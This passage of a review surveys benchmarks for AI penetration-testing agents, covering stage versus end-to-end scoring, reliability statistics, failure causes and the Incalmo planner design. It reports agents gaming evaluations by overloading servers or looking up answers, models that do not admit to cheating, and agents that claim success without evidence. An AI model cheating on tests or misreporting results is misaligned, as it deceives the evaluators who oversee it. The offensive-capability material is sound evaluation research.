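so a run that reaches four of six milestones scores 0.67, even though it fails. Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues, in *AutoPenBench*, also set milestones for each of their 33 tasks, to show where agents get stuck, and Wang and colleagues used eleven to score CheckMate.

A system's average progress is a poor indicator of how often it finishes. In Yu and colleagues' tests, PentestGPT running on GPT-5.1 averaged 0.565 for progress but succeeded in only 25% of its runs.

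### Stage scores and the whole attack

*PentestEval* divides an attack on a web application into six stages. A fixed set of tools collects information about the target. The language model then gathers possible weaknesses, discards those that do not apply, chooses which to try next, writes an exploit and corrects it if it fails to run. Three professional testers independently worked through every scenario, and a panel of five merged their solutions into the reference answers.

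In the stage tests, the model starts each stage with the experts' correct output from the previous stage. This isolates one skill, but it removes every mistake the model would have carried over from earlier stages.

To see how much those mistakes matter, the researchers joined the stages into a pipeline in which GPT-4o worked from its own earlier answers. They ran it three times on each of the 12 scenarios and counted a run as successful only if it reached the end of the attack. They then repeated the test with the experts' answers in place of some of the model's.

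| Stages that used the experts' answers | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Gathering weaknesses | 50% |
| Gathering and discarding weaknesses | 53% |
| Gathering, discarding and choosing weaknesses | 67% |

In the last row, experts chose the weaknesses, and the model only had to write and correct the exploits. It succeeded in 67% of runs, more than twice as often as when it did everything itself. An evaluator who saw only the 67% would greatly overestimate how often the model succeeds on its own.

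The exact percentages for the last three rows are doubtful. The paper also counts the scenarios in which each version succeeded every time or some of the time, and those counts imply rates of at least 56%, 58% and 72%. Each version had only 36 runs, so the step from 50% to 53% is a difference of one run. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the rise from the first row to the last.

*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies that also found that success at single stages does not carry over to a whole attack. The review is not fully independent support, since its evidence includes *PentestEval*'s 31%.

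### Reliability over many steps and many runs

Suppose an attack has *n* steps, and each works with probability *p* regardless of the others. The chance of completing all of them is *pⁿ*. For 32 steps:

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

A system that is 95% reliable at each step earns almost half of the available partial credit but finishes fewer than one run in five. Raising its reliability to 99% per step nearly quadruples its chance of finishing.

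Retrying failed steps also has a large effect. If each step works 80% of the time, a 32-step attack succeeds in fewer than one run in a thousand. If the system can retry each failed step once, with the same 80% chance, each step's success rate rises to 96% and the chance of finishing rises to 27%. Real retries usually help less, because the attempts are not independent.

Real steps also differ in difficulty. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 15.6 steps on a 32-step range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This is close to the 15.3 in the table, but the runs varied less. If every step had a 95% chance of success, about 43% of runs would end before completing 11 steps, whereas the worst Opus run completed 11 and the best 22. The model probably passed the early steps reliably and stalled at a few hard ones,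 so improving its reliability on those would help most. Its best run also completed about 40% more steps than its average, so comparing one model's best run with another's average would mean little.

If a system succeeds with probability *p* in each run, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A system that succeeds in 30% of runs therefore has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all five. The 83% figure is relevant to a defender facing an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the 30% figure is relevant to a company that wants to rely on a single automated test.

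This formula works for one target, but not for an average over many. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a system called PentestAgent succeeded in 31.7% of its runs with GPT-5.1. If every target had offered the same chance of success, three attempts at each would have solved 68% of the targets. PentestAgent solved 50%, because it kept failing on the same ones.

A few runs leave considerable uncertainty about the true success rate, even when all of them succeed. After twelve successes in twelve runs, the exact two-sided 95% interval for that rate extends down to about 74%, since 0.735¹² is 0.025. Expensive tests are often run ten times, which leaves even more uncertainty. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step range in 3 of 10 runs, and a later AISI test found that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The 95% intervals are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so these results alone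 do not establish that the newer version was better.

### Isolated tasks and ranges

Many benchmarks test short, isolated tasks because these are cheap to run and easy to check. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) compared models on isolated challenges, cyber ranges (closed-off simulated networks built for attack and defence exercises) and multiple-choice questions about security. The table shows the percentage each model got right or completed. A dash means the paper gives no result.

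| Model | Knowledge questions | Basic isolated challenges | Harder isolated challenges | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 | 58 | 28 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 75 | 46 | 50 |
| alias1 | 89 | 67 | 31 | 50 |
| alias0 | 88 | 67 | 14 | 30 |

Knowing about security evidently does not guarantee the ability to carry out an attack. The gap between isolated tasks and ranges is less clear. Three of the four models did worse on the ranges than on the basic challenges, but all four did better on the ranges than on the harder challenges. Task difficulty seems to matter at least as much as whether the tasks are isolated.

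The columns also can't be compared directly, because the researchers used a different agent and run limit for the ranges. There were only ten ranges, and several were single practice machines instead of networks. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias0 and alias1.

The gap can be much larger when the range requires a long attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level isolated tasks but finished the 32-step range in 2 of 10 runs. AISI later gave the number of finished runs as 3 of 10.

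### Test conditions that change a score

A run that would have succeeded with more tokens or time is scored as a failure if it reaches its limit first. AISI and the security company Irregular tested this by giving models much larger budgets than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. AISI cautions that its samples were too small for precise success rates.

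Larger budgets cost more, so Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If runs cost $10 each and one in five succeeds, a success costs $50. As the budget grows, this figure should fall at first, then rise once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A tight limit hinders long attacks most. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no model AISI had tested could finish the 32-step range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

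Human help raises scores by an amount that depends on what the person is allowed to do. *PentestEval* tested PentestGPT with security experts operating it and then with an agent in their place. The success rate was 39% with the experts and 31% with the agent, a difference of three runs out of 36. Yu and colleagues allowed less help, using an operator who only carried out the commands that PentestGPT proposed and returned the output.

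Hints can affect scores more. Yu and colleagues told every system which vulnerability its target had, so their results do not measure the ability to find one. *PentestEval* measured the effect of hints directly, in the stage where models rank weaknesses by how useful they would be next. Scores for agreement with the experts averaged 0.25. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.31, and telling them the correct goal of each step raised it to 0.50.

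Safeguards can lower a model's score even when the model has the skill to do the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute disables some safety filters to find out what a model could do. Its results therefore overstate what an ordinary user could get from the same model. *PentestEval* recorded refusals separately so that they would not count as failures of ability.

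A model may also have seen the target, or a published solution, during training. *PentestEval* reduced this risk by customising its targets and keeping the answers private until after the tests. It also compared vulnerabilities from before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no consistent advantage for the older ones. However, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Harder tasks may explain some of the difference.

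An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test, even if the benchmark is newer than the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old records for such cases. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents solved a task this way in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges.

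Most of these tests have no defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that its ranges have no active defenders and do not penalise an attacker for triggering alerts. A run that succeeds on these ranges might have been stopped within minutes at the water utility that CISA tested. Strong defences can make a large difference even without a human response. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded every time on isolated network-attack tasks but never against fully hardened targets.

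CAIBench includes 20-minute matches in which each side has one attacking and one defending agent. GPT-5 won 40% of its matches, drew 40% and lost 20%. These figures depend on the opponent, so they can't be compared with success rates on a range. The review that Markovic describes recommends recording what defenders would notice or suffer, including security alerts, locked accounts and disrupted services.

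### Who decides that a run succeeded

The simplest judge is a program that checks for a flag or for some effect on the target. Agents sometimes pass this check without doing the task. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, agents did this in at least 4.8% of runs by overloading the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. *CVE-Bench v2.0* closed loopholes of this kind, and agents' success rates fell.

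A person can catch such cases by reading the record of the run, but CAISI had too many records to read by hand. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the use of language models as judges. Each judge receives a list of known ways to cheat with examples, the full record of the run, the original score and information about the intended solution. It returns a verdict with a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. The system reports a case if the average confidence of three judges is at least 5.

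People then have to check the judges. CAISI had a person confirm every successful case of cheating it reported. This removes false alarms, but it cannot reveal cases that all the judges missed, so CAISI calls its rates lower bounds. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, evaluators ran their judge on examples of cheating that people had already found, to estimate how many it misses. All five models tested attempted to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI also reads records by hand before it publishes capability results, to check that cheating has not inflated them.

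Human judgements need checking too. When two of Yu and colleagues' researchers separately labelled the causes of 60 failed runs, they agreed on 88% of the labels on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.71. For one rare cause, they agreed 97% of the time but *κ* was only 0.65, because two people who almost never use a label will nearly always agree. The same caution applies to a model judge that looks for rare cheating, since it could be right in almost every run and still miss most of the cases.

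The system that carried out the attack is the least reliable judge of whether it succeeded. In Yu and colleagues' study, the systems claimed success in 132 of 360 runs, of which the researchers confirmed only 69. Counting every claimed success would have nearly doubled the success rate, from 19% to 37%. In one run, PentestGPT received an error from the server and continued as if its command had worked. Asking a model afterwards does not solve the problem, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

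For this reason, the review of 111 studies warns against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it succeeded. A model that misreads the target when it chooses an action may misread the result in the same way. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate check that first looks for the required evidence in the raw output, such as the contents of a particular file. A language model can help with ambiguous cases, but it cannot declare success when the required evidence is missing. If the check fails, the system records the failure so that the planner does not plan its next steps as if the action had succeeded.

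## Where language-model agents fail

To find out which part of an agent failed, researchers compare logs of failed runs with correct solutions, or read the logs for recurring mistakes. They report mistakes in the agent's plan, its actions, its record of what it knows about the target, and its judgement of whether an action worked.

Most failed runs contain several mistakes. Yu and colleagues found nine recurring causes in the 291 failed runs of their study, and the frequencies they report work out to an average of more than four causes per run. The table groups eight of the nine by the part that failed, a grouping slightly different from the paper's.

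| Part | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Repeats something that already failed in the same run | 66.7% |
| Plan | Drifts away from a productive route | 56.0% |
| Action | Knows the weakness but cannot build a working exploit | 80.8% |
| Action | Relies on a program or file that is missing | 56.4% |
| Action | Misuses a suitable tool | 39.9% |
| Action | Gets partway but cannot produce the required evidence | 7.9% |
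| Record | Ties the vulnerability to the wrong program or place | 42.6% |
| Judgement | Accepts inadequate evidence of success | 49.8% |

The ninth cause, repeating a mistake from an earlier run of the same task, appeared in 35.7% of failures. This repetition is only weak evidence of poor memory, because the researchers ran the attempts independently.

Yu and colleagues also recorded the stage at which each run met its main obstacle. In 39% of failed runs, this was confirming where the target was vulnerable, and in 35% it was triggering the vulnerability. In half of all failed runs the agent accepted inadequate evidence at some point, but checking the result was the main obstacle in only 4%. False successes therefore seem mostly to follow an earlier failure and hide it.

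### Irrelevant tasks and abandoned paths

Singer and colleagues wanted to know why existing systems made so little progress on networks of many machines. For each of ten test networks, they wrote a reference solution listing the tasks that led to the goal and a working way to do each one. They then compared these solutions with the systems' logs. They read most of the logs for general patterns and analysed the best baseline system, ExpertPromptShell, in detail. ExpertPromptShell is a language model with a command line and instructions written with an expert at a model developer.

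ExpertPromptShell carried out only 1–30% of tasks correctly, depending on the model and network. Between 47% and 90% of its tasks were unnecessary for the attack. For example, it guessed passwords and attacked services that had no exploitable weakness. PentestGPT often tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own computer. Caldera, which uses no language model, frequently attacked that computer.

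This measure makes the planning look worse than it was. An attacker who does not know the network has to try some approaches that lead nowhere, and the reference solutions include none of these. Incalmo, the researchers' own system, also took over a web server that turned out to be a dead end. A fairer test would be whether each task was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. Attacking the agent's own computer would still fail that test.

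Wang and colleagues, who built CheckMate, examined how Claude Code attacked single vulnerable applications. It was the best existing system in their tests, but its plans were incoherent. It would look for an exploit in one library, switch to another, download something promising and then drop it to write a new exploit for a different target. It also scanned for services more thoroughly in some sessions than in others.

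Claude Code skipped steps in its reasoning as well. A human tester who finds an application would normally identify its version, look up the known exploits and pick the most promising. Claude Code sometimes wrote an exploit from memory instead, which occasionally saved time but made invented details more likely. It also missed indirect clues, such as a URL format typical of one content-management system.

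In one case, Claude Code took 26 steps to break into a server running old messaging software, while CheckMate took three. Claude Code's first scans failed only because it had not asked for enough permissions. Instead of correcting this, it wrote its own scanning programs. It later failed to match the software's version to the most suitable known vulnerability and spent time on two less suitable ones.

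Wang and colleagues do not count how often each weakness occurred, and they chose this case to contrast Claude Code with their own system. Their repeated runs are stronger evidence that Claude Code's performance is unstable. When they ran each task three times, it succeeded all three times on only about 75% of the tasks.

Failed runs in which the agent strays from a productive route often include repeated mistakes, but such repetition is common in other failed runs too. In Yu and colleagues' study, 75% of the failed runs that strayed also repeated an earlier mistake, and the paper's figures imply a rate of 56% among those that did not stray.

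### Wrong and brittle actions

An agent can plan sensibly and still fail to carry out the plan. Singer and colleagues report that ExpertPromptShell got 6–41% of tasks wrong even though they were relevant. The paper describes this figure once as a share of the relevant tasks and once as a share of all tasks. If it is a share of all tasks, the failure rate on relevant tasks was higher. At most 53% of tasks were relevant, so a configuration where relevant tasks that it got wrong made up 41% of all tasks must have failed at least 77% of its relevant ones.

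One such error can end an attack, because an agent that fails to enter a machine cannot discover what is behind it. Even when an agent got in, its access could be fragile. When running on Sonnet 4, ExpertPromptShell often repeated an exploit for every command it ran on a captured machine, instead of setting up a stable connection. Each further machine in the chain then added another point where the attack could fail.

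Some action failures depend on who carries out the commands. Among PentestGPT's failed runs, 27–29% relied on a missing program or file, compared with 61–80% of those by the two autonomous systems that Yu and colleagues tested. A person carried out PentestGPT's commands, which probably explains much of the difference.

All three systems had trouble building the exploit. This problem appeared in about 62% of PentestGPT's failures, whether it used GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 may still have been better at building exploits, because PentestGPT failed less often with it and the remaining failures may have come from harder tasks.

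Claude Code also underused specialised tools, tending to write its own scripts to examine web applications even though thousands of tested scanning templates were available. Scripts can replace missing tools, as they did in one of Peng and colleagues' tests, but writing them takes time and may introduce errors.

### Lost, stale and misfiled facts

The baseline systems in Singer and colleagues' study relied on a plain history of commands and their output. In one run, ExpertPromptShell executed 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of text. A single command's output, mostly file paths, made up about a fifth of that text. Singer and colleagues think such clutter probably makes it harder for a model to keep to a plan, but they did not test this separately.

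Agents also fail when a fact is easy to find but wrong. Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. Markovic reports that they found agents often acted on outdated information or attached a fact to the wrong machine, account or session. They trace most failures of lateral movement (going from one captured machine to another) to an outdated picture of the network. The agent tried stale credentials or routes that no longer matched the network.

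In the building example, the visitor may have noted that a key opens the archive before somebody changed the lock, or may have listed the key under the wrong door. In both cases the plan is consistent with the notes, so a planner that relies on them has no basis for rejecting it.

The review is useful because the same problem recurs across many designs. However, it relies on the causes that the individual studies reported, and Markovic does not say how many failures "most" covers. The review also includes the Incalmo study, so the two are not independent evidence.

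Yu and colleagues describe a failure by EnIGMA, an agent built for hacking competitions, when it ran on GPT-4.1. The agent had to exploit a known vulnerability in a monitoring program, but it mistakenly attributed the vulnerability to a database tool and kept searching for that tool.

### Plausible output taken as proof

False successes contribute to the other failures, because an agent that mistakes a failed action for a successful one adds a false fact to its record and plans from it. The 111-study review found that agents also pass such errors on to other tools and agents.

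When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1, the share of PentestGPT's failed runs in which the agent accepted inadequate evidence fell from 32% to 7%, but EnIGMA's share rose from 81% to 90%. Yu and colleagues suggest that EnIGMA's interactive way of working leads it to keep refining a wrong approach until some weak signal looks like success. The difference between the two systems is large enough to suggest that the scaffold matters here as well as the model.

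### Which failures better tools remove

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, separated failures that better tools can fix from those that remain. They ran five systems with four models on XBOW's web challenges, 13 practice machines and the GOAD network. Two researchers independently classified 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, and settled disagreements by discussion.

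They call 42% of the failures capability gaps. In these, the agent described the right approach but lacked a tool, used it incorrectly, misread its output or lacked some piece of knowledge. The other 58% were complexity barriers, in which the agent had already used its tools successfully but lost its way in the task:

- It forgot earlier findings (18% of all failures).
- It committed too early to one route (16%).
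- It kept exploring and never attacked (12%).
- It completed separate stages but could not join them into one attack (12%).

In an example of early commitment, PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack stolen password data and never considered a flaw in the login check that made cracking unnecessary.

Better tool documentation raised PentestGPT's success rate on the web challenges from 27% to 38%, which supports the idea that engineering can reduce capability gaps. The mix of failure types also changes with the length of the attack. Better tools resolved 68% of failures on the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, but 79% of failures remained on GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps.

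Deng and colleagues argue that the complexity barriers share a cause, which is that agents cannot tell how difficult a route is while they are on it. Their new system, PentestGPT v2, therefore calculates a score for each route:

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

*H* is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the other routes. *E* is the strength of the evidence for the route, *C* is the share of the context window in use, and *S* is the success rate on the route so far. If the score is above 0.6, the system gathers more information. If it is below 0.3, the system attacks, and in between, the language model decides. If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the system abandons the route.

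Suppose a route is long (*H* = 0.8) and is based on a guess (*E* = 0.3), the context window is half full (*C* = 0.5), and a quarter of the attempts have succeeded (*S* = 0.25). The difficulty is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.70, so the system looks for better evidence before attacking.

To measure what each part contributed, the researchers added the parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2:

| Version | Web challenges solved | Practice machines, of 13 | GOAD servers, of 5 |
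|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty scores and tree search as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With separate memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools made no difference on GOAD, as the classification predicts. The GOAD evidence for the other parts is weaker, because each added only one server. The third version added both the scores and a new search method, so the table does not show that estimating difficulty caused the improvement.

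The system's scores could not distinguish a hopeless route from one that needed a new idea. On one practice machine, which used a custom protocol with no public documentation, the system dropped the necessary route after three failed attempts. Deng and colleagues also expect deceptive defences and campaigns lasting weeks to remain difficult.

### Findings that newer models may overturn

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. Singer and colleagues' failure analysis used GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the analysis of Claude Code used Sonnet 4.5. The 200 failures that Deng and colleagues examined came from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Yu and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. The exact failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often current agents fail, especially for wrong commands and misused tools.

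Deng and colleagues claim that better models alone will not remove complexity barriers. This claim also looks less secure than it did in February, because the short 2026 version of Cochise can take over all of GOAD's domains without difficulty scores. That version does have a separate planner, though.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tests PentestGPT with newer models. It compares the original version, running on the open model Kimi K2.5, with a later autonomous version running on Claude Opus 4.8. The autonomous version broke into all three practice machines in every valid run. The original broke into the easiest machine but stalled on the other two after about half of the subtasks. The model and the software both changed, and solutions to all three machines are public, so the comparison shows progress but not what caused it.

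Lovelace and colleagues also tested whether forgetting held agents back by giving both versions an extra memory of what they had already explored. Neither version succeeded more often, and the older one took nearly three times as long to reason in each cycle. The autonomous version never repeated a task with the same objective even without the extra memory, so there was no such repetition to prevent. The older version still forgot earlier work in one of its stalled runs, where it analysed the same evidence again as if for the first time.

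The researchers then gave the autonomous version a longer target and a newer model, Claude Opus 5. All three runs used up their 60 decisions without gaining any access. Nearly all of the 56 to 59 tasks in each run explored or tested the target's services. Two of the final records contain no exploitation attempts, although a crash had erased one such task from one run. The third contains four, all of which failed. The software had stored every finding, and no task was an exact repeat, but the agent kept investigating smaller questions about the same two services instead of choosing a way in.

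Three runs on one target are a small sample, but they are good evidence that endless exploration persists in models newer than those of 2025, and that better memory will not fix it. Peng and colleagues' tests with newer models showed that false successes persist too.

### Matching remedies to failures

When an agent fails because its actions are wrong or brittle, the remedy is to give it simpler actions. In Incalmo, the model specifies a whole task, such as scanning a network, and a tested program carries it out, so the model has fewer details to get wrong. A human plan would not help much with these failures, because putting tasks in the right order does not make the commands correct.

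An external planner like CheckMate's may help with skipped steps, abandoned attempts and repetition, because it works out the available actions from their preconditions and keeps track of those already tried. The planner also has to make some of the decisions about what to do next, because storing the plan in software is not enough to stop endless exploration. In the Opus 5 runs, a program checked every task's dependencies and kept the record, but the model still made those decisions.

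Even good suggestions may only save an agent effort. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records verified facts in a graph and suggests what to try next. On the hard challenges it solved, the suggestions cut the number of rounds by about 48%, but they did not enable it to solve any others.

Agents need a better record to avoid relying on stale or misfiled facts, whichever planner they use. The 111-study review recommends storing each credential with its source, its owner, the target on which the agent may use it and its expiry date. Without checks on these details, an external planner would produce a consistent plan from false facts. Catching false successes requires the separate check on evidence that Yu and colleagues propose.

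A human-written plan is most useful when somebody knows the right order of steps in advance. It can require the agent to identify an application's version before trying an exploit, or to stop exploring after a set number of tasks and attack. Like Deng and colleagues' difficulty scores, such limits may cut off the only route that would have worked.

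## Incalmo: a language model that plans and specialised programs that act

In Incalmo, a language model decides what to do next but never writes the commands to do it. Singer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built it after finding that existing systems pursued irrelevant tasks and carried out many relevant ones incorrectly. They took the idea from human red teams, which think in terms of whole tasks, such as gaining control of a server, and rely on well-tested tools for the details.

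### The planner, the task agents and the services

The model can order five kinds of task: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search a machine for useful information, and copy data out. Each has a task agent, which in the standard version is an ordinary program with no language model.

The model writes its commands as short Python functions. A function can contain a loop, so in one reply the model can look up which networks are visible from outside and request a scan of each. This keeps its output short. Sonnet 4 averaged about 7,200 output tokens per attack.

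Three services support the model and the task agents:

- The environment state service keeps a database of what the attack has found, such as machines and the software on them. Small programs read the tools' output and update the database.
- The attack graph service uses that database to work out which routes to a target might be open.
- The command-and-control service keeps a connection to every captured machine, so that an agent can act there without breaking in again.

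The language model is the planner, the task agents are the executors, and the programs that read tool output are the perceptor. The model looks up a fact when it needs one, so its context window doesn't have to hold the whole history.

Older attack-graph tools usually assume complete knowledge of the network. Incalmo's attack-graph service instead uses what the attack has found so far, with a simple exhaustive search that Singer and colleagues consider fast enough for hundreds of machines. The service can recommend a next step, but the model does not have to request or follow a recommendation.

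### One task from order to result

Suppose the model has captured a web server and issues a command to move to a database server. The movement agent queries the attack graph service for possible routes. The service checks Incalmo's database for known weaknesses on the target and for machines that can reach it. The agent then searches its library for a program that matches one of those weaknesses and runs it. If this works, the command-and-control service takes over the connection, Incalmo's database records the newly captured machine, and the model receives a report of the result. If it fails, the model receives an error and chooses another task.

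In the building example, the model would say "enter the archive", and a program would find the right door and turn the key.

The agents also solve some small planning problems themselves. Singer and colleagues describe a run with Sonnet 4 on a network modelled on Equifax's. The model took over one web server, which didn't help, and then another, which held credentials for the databases. It used these to take over the databases, then told an agent to copy the data out. The agent found that the data could leave through a web server, so the model didn't have to plan that route.

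### Forty networks and three measures

To test Incalmo, Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Emulated networks run real software on virtual machines, so a command can fail in all the ways it could on a real network, whereas an action in CAGE 4 cannot.

The researchers designed ten of the networks by hand. One imitates Equifax's network, with 48 databases, and another draws on the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator. The other eight have layouts from earlier research or typical company networks, such as a chain in which each machine holds credentials for another.

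A program generated the remaining 30. It creates two to four subnetworks, connects them at random, and puts 7 to 15 machines in each. It then marks 30% of the machines on the internal subnetworks as goals and places a vulnerability or a configuration mistake at each step on a path to them. A second program checks that every goal is reachable. An attacker can therefore break into all 40 networks, so the benchmark does not test how a system behaves on a secure one.

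The goals are critical assets: data to copy out in 10 networks, and machines to gain full control of in the other 30. A network has between 2 and 48 of them. Each system gets five trials per network, with a limit of 75 minutes per trial. If *C* is the set of critical assets in a network and *Gₜ* the set that the system takes in trial *t*, the three measures are:

- Success: whether the system took at least one asset in at least one trial
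- Reliability: the number of trials, out of five, in which it took at least one asset
- TotalAcquisition: |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ ∪ … ∪ *G*₅| / |*C*|, the share of all the assets that it took in at least one trial.

Suppose a network has four assets and a system attacks it in five trials. The system takes only the first asset in three trials, the second and third in another, and nothing in the last. It has Success, a Reliability of 4 and a TotalAcquisition of 75%, although it never took more than half of the assets in a single trial.

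Success is a generous measure because it requires only one successful trial in five, which could happen by luck. Singer and colleagues argue that human red teams are judged in a similar way, since they need to reach only one important asset.

### Results on all forty networks

Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo with ExpertPromptShell, the best of the existing systems in their earlier tests. Both used Sonnet 4.

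| Result | Incalmo, networks out of 40 | ExpertPromptShell, networks out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least one asset | 37 | 3 |
| Took at least one asset in all five trials | 28 | 0 |
| Took at least half of the assets across the trials | 21 | 0 |
| Took all of the assets across the trials | 9 | 0 |

The gap is far too large to be luck, and it does not depend on the generous definition of Success, because Incalmo was also perfectly reliable on 28 networks. ExpertPromptShell never took more than 24% of a network's assets. The two systems tied only on three networks, where neither took anything, so ExpertPromptShell had no successes that Incalmo missed.

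Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The 54-minute attack copied data from all 48 databases in the Equifax-inspired network. Elsewhere, the paper gives a range of 14 to 70 minutes for taking every asset, so the maximum time is not entirely clear. The costs exclude the work of writing the task agents, and a company would have to do more of that work for any weakness the existing agents do not cover.

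Incalmo was much better at getting into networks than at finding every asset. In some trials, the model stopped after taking one asset. In many, it did not query the attack graph service, which could have provided further routes. Singer and colleagues suspect that models' training data contains few examples of people using attack graphs on networks of many machines.

The three complete failures had the same cause. Those networks required one scan from outside and another from inside, and the model did not seem to understand that the two scans could give different results. Prepared task agents cannot correct this mistake, because the model has to order the second scan.

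### Which parts made the difference

Testing every combination of system and model on all 40 networks could have cost $270,000 and taken 937 days, so Singer and colleagues used smaller sets of networks to find out which parts mattered.

| Version of Incalmo | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete, with each of ten language models | Success on 6 to 9 of 10 networks |
| Without the model's access to the state and attack graph services | Success on 1 to 5 fewer networks, depending on the model |
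| With 19 low-level actions in place of the five tasks | No success on any of 10 networks, with any of the ten models |
| With a language model in place of all five task agents | No success on any of 3 networks |
| With a language model in place of the movement agent only | Success on all 3 networks |

The ten models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Taken together, the small models succeeded on nine of the ten networks with Incalmo, while larger models using ExpertPromptShell succeeded on two. This result is the basis for the claim that the level at which a model gives instructions matters more than its size. Small models could still waste time. In one trial, Haiku 3.5 lost 35 minutes by taking over the same 15 web servers twice.

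One version gave the model 19 low-level actions, such as reading a file, from the same library that the task agents use, so the model had little opportunity to get a command wrong. It still failed, which suggests that combining many small steps is hard even when each step works. The limited choice of actions may also have hurt its performance, since Sonnet 4 took data from two of these ten networks with an unrestricted command line but from none with the 19 actions.

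The evidence for the services is weaker. To illustrate their benefit, the paper counts three networks for GPT-4o mini without them and eight for GPT-4o with them. Because the models differ, this example provides little evidence about the services' effect, although the comparison across all the models also favours having them.

The earlier problems returned when language models replaced the task agents. Sonnet 3.5, limited to ten exchanges per task, could do most of the five agents' jobs one at a time, but no attack succeeded when it did all five. Sonnet 4 gave similar results. Singer and colleagues call the results promising for every task except searching a machine for information.

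The study did not test a version that replaced the language model with a simple fixed rule for choosing among the same five tasks. It therefore shows that a language model can plan an attack at this level, but not that the attack needs one. Ten models of very different ability all succeeded on most of the networks, so the planning left to the language model may be fairly easy.

### Caldera and the other systems on ten networks

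Singer and colleagues picked their baseline in earlier tests, which used the same ten networks as most of the ablations. Caldera, the only system tested without a language model, had a library of more than 1,000 actions and several strategies for choosing among them. Singer and colleagues report only the most exhaustive strategy, because the others made no progress, and even that one took no critical assets.

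The comparison with Caldera is weak evidence about planning without language models, because Caldera's built-in planners do not search ahead. Caldera also lacked Incalmo's task agents, so the two systems differed in both planner and executor. The software that controls captured machines accounts for little of the difference in results, because Incalmo uses Caldera's.

The language-model systems were also not all tested on equal terms. PentestGPT had three trials per network instead of five, because a person had to type in its commands, and it stopped after at most six commands. OpenAI's reasoning models and GPT-5 are absent because their safeguards stopped them from carrying out attacks. One of them might have been a stronger baseline than Sonnet 4.

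### How much of the result belongs to the model

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, object that this kind of abstraction hides the syntax errors and unexpected failures that usually stop a real agent. The task agents deal with these problems, so a high score does not show that the model could have recovered from them itself. They direct this criticism at MHBench, but the abstraction is part of Incalmo. ExpertPromptShell attacked the same networks through an ordinary command line, so its scores reflect its errors.

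The objection is right if Incalmo's score is meant to measure the model. Singer and colleagues' tests support it, since Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks when it had to do the agents' work. The objection matters less to a company that wants to test its network, because the company has no reason to care whether a model or a program wrote the commands.

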